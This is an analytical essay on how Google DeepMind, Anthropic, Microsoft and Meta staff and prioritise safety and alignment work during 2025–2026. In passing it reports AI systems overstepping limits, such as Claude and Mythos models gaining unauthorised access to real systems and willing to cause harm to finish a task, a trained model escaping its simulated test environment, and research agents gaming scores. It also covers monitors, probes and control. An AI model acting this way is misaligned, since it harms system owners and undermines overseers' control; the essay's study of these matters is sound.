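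Two months later, Google also moved its responsible-AI work into Google DeepMind. UKTN (2024) reported that the aim was a more unified department that could efficiently build safety research into development. Both reorganisations therefore brought long-term researchers closer to the people who make products.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes how Dragan's organisation divided the work. The first two groups below made up the AGI safety team.

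| Group | Task | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Alignment | Supervising and understanding much more capable models | Long-term alignment research |
| Frontier Safety | Writing the Frontier Safety Framework and testing for dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic-risk evaluation |
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for current Gemini models | Product safety |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Alignment with differing values and viewpoints | Some of each |

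The AGI safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted, and the growth figures relied on one admittedly arbitrary way of counting. These figures exclude the people who worked on present-day safety.

The boundary with Gemini Safety was loose. In the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a reader asked why the AGI safety team did so little work on defences that it could test against current attacks. A team member replied that other teams did most of that work, and that Gemini Safety, for example, ran many automated attacks on the models. Several of the AGI safety team's projects also aimed at methods that people could test immediately. But the team member guessed that working only on current practice would slow AGI safety research roughly tenfold, because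 most product-safety work has little to do with misalignment. The reply applied only while models were still not very capable, a qualification that became important later.

### Where the reporting lines meet

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, reports to Dragan. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that she had started as head of safety and now co-led Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. His team only advises. If he thinks Google should not launch a model, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she takes the recommendation one level higher. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule all of them.

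Shah objects to the idea that his team needs a veto because he thinks it treats safety staff as the company's adversaries, when their job is to give decision makers the right information. This is a good argument when people disagree about the facts, but it is less convincing when they disagree only about how long a delay is worth accepting, because more information won't settle that. Dragan also has to judge Shah's objections while sharing responsibility for finishing the model. OpenAI gave Mia Glaese much the same conflict in July 2026, at least seven months after Google DeepMind gave it to Dragan.

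In return, Shah has a manager who can get his team's methods into Gemini. This is difficult because Google has to produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from speaking many languages to answering quickly, and a change meant to improve safety can damage something that seems unrelated. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and Shah advises outsiders to treat it as if it were apathetic, although he believes its leaders care.

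If he is right, the two kinds of safety work compete for a place in Gemini's training as well as for people and compute. A fix for a current user complaint will probably get that place before a precaution against a model that doesn't exist yet. Engineers can add filters outside the model more easily, but filters don't solve every problem.

The AGI safety team has a second link to senior management through Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist. He has served as the team's executive sponsor and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), leads an internal AGI Safety Council. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. Legg's standing may well protect the AGI safety team, much as Ilya Sutskever's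 seems to have protected Superalignment for its first few months. If so, that protection depends on Legg staying and keeping his influence.

### How the team chooses its projects

Most members of the AGI safety team choose their own work. A researcher who wants to start a project has to find enough colleagues to keep it moving and convince Shah that it could plausibly reduce risk. In early 2025, Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. Frontier Safety's leaders assign people to tasks more often, presumably because each new model has to be tested even if nobody finds the work interesting.

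Shah favours projects in two categories. One is work that Google DeepMind will clearly want to adopt, even if that is years away. The other is work that is hard to do outside a lab because it needs a lot of compute, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge of how they were made. He used to think his researchers should work on whatever mattered most. He changed his mind because these two categories already contained plenty of important work, and the alternatives did not look much more important.

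A researcher who wants to work on a project that doesn't fit Google's needs can often do so by supervising people outside the company, though this takes some staff time. About ten team members were doing a substantial amount of this supervision in early 2025. Over the previous year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

The method helps keep product work from crowding out the team's research, because a product manager who wants an alignment researcher's help has to persuade that researcher, and probably Shah, that the task matters for AGI safety. It also reduces the risk that an isolated team will produce work that nobody uses. But it depends heavily on Shah's judgement. If he comes to believe that current models are the best place to study alignment, much of the team may move to that work without anyone reassigning them. His preference for work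 that the company will adopt also makes near-term projects easier to defend, because researchers can more easily show that a method suits the current Gemini than a model five years away.

### More people or more compute?

OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a shortage of compute. Shah said in early 2025 that none of his team's projects were short of compute and that he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. His team was short of people instead. He estimated that, for increases of up to 25%, adding a given percentage of staff would have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of compute. He limited the estimate to 25% because a team that grows too quickly can reach the point where another recruit makes it less effective.

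The comparison is between percentages, so it does not directly tell Google how to spend its money. Let S be what the team's staff cost in a year and K what its compute costs. An extra dollar increases staff by a fraction 1/S or compute by a fraction 1/K, so on Shah's estimate a dollar spent on staff is worth

10 × K / S

times as much as a dollar spent on compute. If the two bills are equal, staff are ten times the better purchase. Compute would be the better one only if the team spent less than a tenth as much on it as on salaries, which seems unlikely for people who experiment on large models. (The calculation assumes that new recruits cost about as much as current staff and are about as good.)

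Shah made this estimate while recruiting, and applicants like to hear that people are the scarce resource. Still, he could have attracted applicants without giving a ratio, and Google has unusual access to processors because it designs its own. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that Shah's 2025 answers to common worries about joining mostly still held.

The estimate makes Google's hiring harder to understand, since one would expect the company to quickly add staff who would help so much. But Shah wrote in early 2025 that the team would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the December interview, wrote in his notes on it that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. This may have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of suitable candidates or the difficulty of absorbing them. Executives, not Shah,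 decide the number of posts, and they may also be limiting it in favour of other priorities. By July 2026 the team was hiring again in every area of its work.

Compute could become the limit later. Shah sees little need to prepare now for AI systems that do alignment research, because he expects any system that can speed up AI development to speed up alignment in much the same way, provided the company is willing to spend compute on it. Other teams at Google would want the same processors then, and the AGI safety team has no published claim to a share of them.

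He also conceded in 2025 that more urgent matters constantly put pressure on AGI safety and push it back at least to some degree. He considered the size of the effect an open question and gave no estimate, but few lab employees have described crowding out at their own company so plainly. As counterevidence, he pointed to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling severe risks from its models. A small team had to get many people across a very large company to agree before publishing it, and he thinks those people would have ignored the team if Google didn't take the subject seriously.

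### Applied Interpretability, a bridge to production

In 2025, the AGI safety team set up an Applied Interpretability subteam to bring interpretability research into Google's products, since very few interpretability methods were in use on commercial systems. The subteam was to find out which methods could make deployed models safer. It began with one researcher, Arthur Conmy, and whoever he could hire.

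Conmy ran the subteam day to day, but its members formally reported to Neel Nanda, the interpretability team's lead, and so remained inside the AGI safety team. Conmy, Nanda and Shah would decide which requests for short-term help to take on, based on their value for AGI safety rather than commercial need. They expected new members to split their time evenly between new research and applying known methods, but warned that this would vary a lot.

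They also had a rule that the subteam should switch to a different problem if a method that reads a model's internals could not beat something simple, such as changing the model's standing instructions. This protects against researchers forcing their favourite technique into a product to prove it is useful.

A typical method is the probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For example, a probe might detect patterns that tend to appear when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can take much less computation than running a second large model on every conversation.

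The first step toward using probes was Conmy's work with Gemini Safety on ordinary violations of Google's content policies, rather than on distant risks. He had to get access to the model's internals inside software that engineers had heavily optimised for speed. This was tedious, but later projects could reuse the result. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the interpretability researchers then helped put protections against misuse into production and published some of what they had learned. They also credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on such protections well before it needed them, which mattered because probes affect so many parts of its systems.

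This is good research transfer because long-term researchers gained practical experience and a way to get their work into Gemini, while product staff got a tool they might not have built themselves. However, the tool that reached production defends against people misusing a model. Catching a model that deceives its developers is a different problem, because engineers can collect examples of harmful requests and check a probe against them, but they have no reliable examples of a capable model hiding its aims. Shah and Farquhar think alignment tests that would withstand a deceptive model are hugely important but apparently very intractable.

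The even division of time was an expectation for new recruits, but neither half was protected, and the team has not reported whether the split held. If the probes need constant maintenance, practical work could easily take up more than half of their time.

### The turn to production

In the July summary, Shah and Farquhar write that they are "now fully in the midgame" and focus more on getting their methods into production. The clearest example is the Deep Alignment group. The AGI safety team previously avoided Gemini's current priorities because those priorities took a lot of effort and seemed like poor models of future risks. Deep Alignment now looks for projects that should carry over to future systems and works closely with Gemini teams to put them into use.

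They give three reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will one day speed up AI research that alignment methods may transfer directly. Choices that companies make now may also shape later models, as they have with readable chains of thought. And if progress is very fast, one of the next Gemini models could be doing AI research, and it would need to be aligned by then.

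In the hiring post, Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to useful work on present ones. They mention research inspired by the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. They expect to spend a growing fraction of their effort on implementation, mainly through Deep Alignment and control (preventing a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned). They also expect Google's safety to depend on their control measures in the near future. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, which suggests that the concern behind these measures was realistic.

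The team's leaders decided on this and published their reasons, so it doesn't look like crowding out. It is also consistent with what the team said in 2024, that it wanted to keep practical work secondary only while models were not very capable. The leaders also admitted they had been late, which people inventing an excuse for a retreat would be unlikely to do.

The history of the Frontier Safety Framework is also encouraging, because a research team that hands over much of what it starts can go back to research. In 2024 the AGI safety team did much of the work on the framework itself, but by 2026 the work was spread across many Google teams. The AGI safety team still conducts risk assessments, but it no longer has to do most of the work.

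Other evidence points toward absorption. Shah said in December that over the past year or two his team had come to need more people who would "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and more software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers. A team that hires for implementation will find it harder to return to open-ended research, because its members will have been chosen for other work. In July the team's leaders also said they had less flexibility than before to shape the work around the people they hired, because they had taken on more ongoing responsibilities. Unlike a finished paper, a monitor for Google's internal agents needs regular maintenance for as long as the agents run.

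The team still works on safety for much stronger AI systems, including through amplified oversight, which aims to let weak supervisors train strong AI systems well. Its main method is debate, in which AI models argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. Google DeepMind has published a theoretical advance that makes it harder for a dishonest debater to hide a flaw among many difficult sub-arguments. The amplified oversight group now spends most of its effort on experiments, which Google DeepMind has not yet published.

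Much of the team's other work is aimed at nearer-term AI. Farquhar and Shah explain that by "future systems" they typically mean AI of roughly human intelligence that greatly speeds up research, not superintelligence. Shah usually plans between three months and five years ahead and thinks it would be hubris to claim to have foreseen every problem with superintelligence. He may be right, but this purpose is more modest than Superalignment's was, and a team with a five-year horizon has less reason to refuse work on next year's model.

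### What outsiders can check

Written commitments could reassure outsiders, but Google DeepMind has made few. One reader of the team's 2024 summary was alarmed that the Frontier Safety Framework contained none, and called its promise to draw up a plan once a model reached a warning level "a baseline of zero". The team had already acknowledged the lack of commitments, arguing that the science was too young for them and that the important thing was whether Google did the work.

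Shah has since told 80,000 Hours that commitments don't bind companies, because a company can always get out of a promise in a blog post, and that Anthropic had already softened some of its own. OpenAI's treatment of its 20% pledge supports his view. He would rather have outside auditors with real access, or detailed public scorecards. He also says he trusts Google's statements more than other companies' because Google is so cautious about making them. Google is his employer, though he was speaking for himself. Without a promise or an auditor, the AGI safety team's resources depend on the goodwill of a few executives.

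The dispute over Gemini 3 Pro shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety, suspected that Google DeepMind was leaving inconvenient information out of the model's safety report. The report gave no numerical results for one test that was important in ruling out a critical level of hacking ability. Shah explained that his colleagues were still developing the test. Mowshowitz also thought that the standard for what counts as dangerous help with weapons had risen along with the models' abilities. Shah replied that the team had learned what to test for and had made its evaluations more rigorous, but he acknowledged that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts.

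Limits on publication make the team's shift toward production work especially hard to judge. The AGI safety team doesn't publish most of its work on mitigations, and in 2024 a member explained that practical safety work is largely operational tasks that don't make good papers. Some of it also involves details of Gemini that Google keeps secret, although researchers can often repeat an experiment on an open model and publish that. The number of Google DeepMind safety papers on the Future of Life Institute's list fell each year from 2023 to 2025, while the team was growing for at least part of that time. Publication picked up again in early 2026, so there is no clear sign of a lasting decline.

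Departures are no easier to interpret. In February 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute announced that it had recruited Geoffrey Irving from the lab. Farquhar and Shah say that former members now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They count this as an investment in the field, which is reasonable. But people are the team's scarcest resource, so each departure is also a loss, and Farquhar and Shah don't say how many have left or why.

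Google has not published a budget for the team either. The closest thing to one is Shah's 2025 remark that he was unsure whether Google had spent more on its technical AGI safety team than Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had spent on technical AGI safety. He had only skimmed a list of the funder's grants, and he left out Google's spending on related teams. Even an exact total would not show how much went to long-term research after the work on Gemini expanded.

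So far the shift looks more like success than absorption, because the team chose it, gave reasons that fit its earlier views and kept a research programme with no immediate use. This could change quickly if the people who now work on debate have to maintain monitors and probes instead. Farquhar and Shah wrote that alignment is the only approach they know of that might work for very powerful AI, and that they don't want to lose sight of it. They did not say how many researchers they would keep on it.

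## Anthropic's alignment research and its staff transfers of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic moved engineers from product work, and researchers from building new models, to safety work. Usually product work draws people away from safety instead. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, by contrast, have been moving closer to its main product. Anthropic's totals combine several kinds of safety work, and the engineers whose destinations it described went to security, reliability and privacy, so long-term alignment research may have gained a lot from the transfers or almost nothing.

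### Teams that do both kinds of work

According to Anthropic, its alignment researchers try to ensure that future models remain helpful, honest and harmless, and they also develop the persona of Claude, the character that customers talk to today. They build the methods and datasets for training this character, and they test how models behave in a wide range of circumstances. A researcher can therefore move from long-term research to product work without changing teams.

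A separate Safeguards organisation builds the protections around deployed models and maintains the rules for users. A research team works close to it, and when Anthropic described that team's plans, it expected this closeness to give researchers quick feedback on whether their methods work and experience putting them into production. Google DeepMind makes the same case for research transfer in describing its Applied Interpretability subteam. Anthropic also has an interpretability team and a red-teaming team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses.

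In a hiring post for some of this work, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, staff asked for people with a strong machine-learning background and said they needed no safety experience. If that is right, a good engineer from a model-training team can be useful in safeguards fairly soon. It is less clear that the same engineer could quickly take up a research question about systems nobody has built.

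### A roadmap without a date for alignment

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The new version requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic wants these goals to be a "forcing function", because many of them need people in different departments to work together. This could help alignment research, which rarely has a deadline to weigh against a product launch.

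As of 19 October 2026, the Anthropic roadmap contained these goals.

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| Safeguards | Investigate some cyberattacks that misuse Claude with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
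| Policy | Publish a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Policy | Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Alignment | None | None |

That day, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", while it considers which goals would be most effective for alignment. The goal was named after the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic said it had met parts of the goal, such as keeping the constitution public and using interpretability in its alignment assessments. It had also looked for holes in its own arguments that its models are safe, though less extensively than it had intended. It had stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the constitution because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. The only promise it retained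 was to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible, and Anthropic explained its decision more fully than most companies would. Still, alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal. The retired goal mostly concerned current models, so it would not have helped much with research on systems that people cannot supervise. On the same page, Anthropic says that its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then.

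When Anthropic falls behind on a goal, it reports this and can choose a new date. The roadmap lists no penalty for this. In May, for instance, the company postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September. This research explores unusually strict protections that might take years to put in place, such as running AI work on isolated networks. Anthropic moved the resources to ordinary hardening of its systems because it judged the safety benefits to be greater. Urgent work took priority over long-range research, but this was an honest change of priorities because Anthropic compared the two and published its reason. In October Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the research goals, although it had left matching physical security controls aside "in favor of other work".

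thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that these are public goals and not commitments. Anthropic does say it will strive not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to carry it out. There is also one firmer link to the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that once Anthropic's models cross a threshold for automating AI research, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. That does little for alignment while the roadmap has no alignment goal to pursue.

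All full-time employees receive the unredacted roadmap, which the public can't see, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. The trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy or ask whether something is one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that the chief executive, the board and the trust are among those who can veto big advances in capability. These powers concern models and risks, so an alignment researcher whose manager lends her to another team for six months would have trouble invoking any of them.

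### The April transfers

Anthropic began moving product engineers in early April, three months before the summer's security incidents, so the incidents can't have caused the move. The company did, however, describe the move in its post about the incidents, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls could not handle.

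About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated from reinforcement learning and pretraining, the first large stage of training, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before its members went back, and most teams had met them by early summer.

This was a staff loan that ended when the borrowed people had finished a defined piece of work. Such a condition can protect the lending team if someone enforces it, and in this case most of the people seem to have returned to their teams. The condition protected product teams, however, and as far as Anthropic's description shows, the loan sent nobody to long-term alignment research. The company also said that the security effort superseded other work "including research" where necessary, but did not say whose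 research. Alignment researchers may have lost time in the same weeks that product engineers were joining the wider safety effort.

Anthropic also overhauled its reinforcement learning environments in April, which probably helped alignment more. These environments are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly built one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the system and told the environments' owners to test and repair them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

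Here the people building the models had to do alignment work themselves without joining a safety team, so no count of transfers would include them. Their work concerned the next model, not a distant one, but it addressed a cause of misalignment and left the alignment researchers with fewer faults to deal with later.

### The summer incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the model was allowed to use the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and they had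 been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI also paused some of its training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Predictability also matters to alignment researchers, who can't plan a two-year project around pauses that executives call at short notice.

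The incidents also led to some research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments, then tested it in simulations, some of them modelled on the summer's events. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Several public Claude models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Anthropic concluded that its investment in the spring was a major reason for the difference. That conclusion is flattering to the company, but the comparison does support it. The experiment is a good example of urgent work and research helping each other, because Anthropic used it to study how misalignment arises as well as how to stop the latest case.

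### The November transfers and the delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it to advance alignment. He would not have said so in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. His argument also supports doing alignment research on current models.

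On 30 November Amodei reported what Anthropic had done since. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). More than 100 others were now following, including some of the company's senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

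| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People moved | About 150 product engineers, and an unstated number of researchers | Dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others |
| Where from | Product teams, pretraining, reinforcement learning | Mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference for the first group; unstated for the second |
| Where to | Security, reliability, privacy, safeguards | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards |
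| Condition for return | Exit criteria for each team | None reported |

The second round is more promising for alignment, since alignment is at least on the list and the first group came mainly from teams with closely related skills. But Anthropic gave no breakdown, and security could easily account for most of the people. In the same essay, Amodei described a great deal of security work, including finding and fixing more than 18,000 flaws in the company's own systems. The alignment work he described was mainly about better training environments and data for the next model. It also included a longer-term plan to assess whether major new algorithms are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, before using them in training.

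Even many recruits might not help long-term research at first, because the existing alignment researchers would probably have to train them. Rohin Shah had a similar worry about growth above 25% at Google DeepMind.

The missing end date matters more for November's transfers than it would have for April's. If the move is permanent, alignment may have gained experienced people, but if it is a loan, the pretraining team will want them back when the next run starts in January, just as they are becoming useful. Senior leaders will be especially hard to keep. Whether they are still doing safety work in the spring would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the number who moved.

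Sceptics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished one set of training runs and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers is costly in itself. Both could be right, because lending people out is least disruptive during a natural gap between runs. The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. But investors had apparently known about the delay for a month, because *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's October filing mentioned a training delay over security concerns.

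A smaller measure could give safety researchers a lasting advantage. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use, which would give them up to two weeks with the best available model before capabilities researchers can use it for their work. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

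### Can AI do the alignment research?

Staff transfers matter less if AI systems can do much of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence from Anthropic. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

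For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's result and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five tests. With a geometric mean, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing the easy cases. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

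On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

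Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact, which suggests that it is very hard for anyone to guess a working method without running experiments. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded the cases they caught.

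Even so, an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $4 excludes the processors that train the test models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents in an earlier Anthropic demonstration worked for a total of 800 hours on a safety problem and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They recovered 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week.

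Whether this moves the bottleneck from staff to compute depends on who checks the results. As a rough illustration, suppose that agents produce g candidate results for each unit of compute, C, and that each of H researchers can check k results in the same time. The team then gets

min(g·C, k·H)

results that it can rely on. When an automatic test does the checking, k is very large and compute sets the limit. A team in that position should ask for processors before it asks for people. When people have to judge each result, k is small, and extra compute mostly produces a longer queue. If someone needed half a day to check each of 150 methods, the job would take 75 working days.

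Anthropic ran into this second limit in the spring, when its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments faster than people could review them. Reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Checking environments for faults was a fairly concrete task. Chen and colleagues say that they chose faults with good public tests, and that supervising systems more capable than people is much harder to score.

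*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the strongest argument against relying on agents for such research. Some important alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people and AI systems may share blind spots when they judge the results. Even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, a company could collect a large body of convincing work that contains a serious error and conclude that its next model is safe. Skilled people therefore probably remain the bottleneck in long-term alignment research for now, and their time becomes more valuable as agents produce more work for them to judge.

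Automation also helps product safety first. In October Anthropic reported that an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons safeguards matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where people took weeks or months. If this reduces safety staff's routine work, they could spend more time on harder questions, but the company could equally decide that it needs fewer staff.

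Anthropic has given an unusual glimpse of how much compute safety gets. In one week of July, safety received 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for the part that AI drives, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If AI-driven work uses a fraction a of all the research compute, it uses

0.12a / 0.06 = 2a

of the compute for safety. Safety research at Anthropic was thus about twice as automated, by this measure, as its research overall. The figures cover one week that the company picked, before the November transfers, and the newspaper does not report how much of "safety" is long-term alignment. But if compute becomes the limit for a growing part of the research, a 6% share will constrain it more than the arrival of 100 engineers will help.

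The same article reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. This means that Anthropic's lawyers consider the competition real enough to mention, though it isn't a confession, since companies list even unlikely problems in such documents. The draft also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. With overlapping releases, borrowed researchers may never have a quiet quarter in which to return to their own work.

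### The race and the people who left

Amodei justifies competing at all by what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He admits a tension in this strategy, which works best for the leading company even though a company in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

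thezvi considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, the six weeks Anthropic gave its alignment researchers must be weighed against the time that Anthropic, by competing, has taken from them and from alignment researchers everywhere. Nobody can measure that lost time, and it may be much longer than six weeks.

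*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, of actions that seemed to him to contradict Anthropic's message. The list includes about $500 billion in compute deals, heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and the new scaling policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the compute deals and the research were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as waiting until June, when it had stronger safeguards, to generally release the Mythos-class models it had in February. He thinks this delay gave up a significant part of a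 lead of several months.

The decision about Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for product safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will do the same for long-term alignment research, which would require compute and researchers year after year without leading to a release.

Some of Anthropic's researchers have concluded that working there is not enough. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Joe Benton left one of the company's safety teams to hold AI companies to account, as Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports. He wrote that many safety researchers want to do right by the world but feel their companies are trapped, because if the companies stop, less careful rivals will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

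Amodei's September essay came out within days of Coxon's resignation and did not name him. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point, and differed only in that Amodei would not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. The November delay partly removed that difference, since Anthropic then slowed down alone, though only by six weeks. The resignations have a more immediate effect on the alignment teams, which lost Benton's experience in safety research. An engineer who arrives from the inference team may need a long time to build comparable experience.

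## Microsoft and Meta: teams cut or absorbed by product groups

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. Two years later, Meta also cut staff at its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory. None of these was an alignment team. The first two worked on matters such as bias, privacy and harm to users, which is closer to product safety, and FAIR did basic research with no particular safety purpose. The cuts are therefore poor evidence of how a company treats people who study the control of superintelligent systems, but better evidence of what happens to a team that ships nothing when its company is rushing to release products. There is a recording of a Microsoft manager explaining this in the case of its team.

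When a company disbands a team, the team's work may continue elsewhere in the company, turn into product work, or stop. Headlines rarely show which of these happened, and companies tend to claim that the work continues elsewhere.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The team belonged to Microsoft's Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. Most public information about the team's closure comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which relied on current and former employees. Those employees were unhappy about the closure, but Platformer also obtained an internal memo and audio of an important meeting.

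At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles, partly through a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might cause. More recently they had been looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into all its products.

In October 2022 a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on the organisation to get OpenAI's latest models and their successors to customers quickly, so much of the team would move elsewhere in the company. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressure would remain.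 He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would happen inside the product groups.

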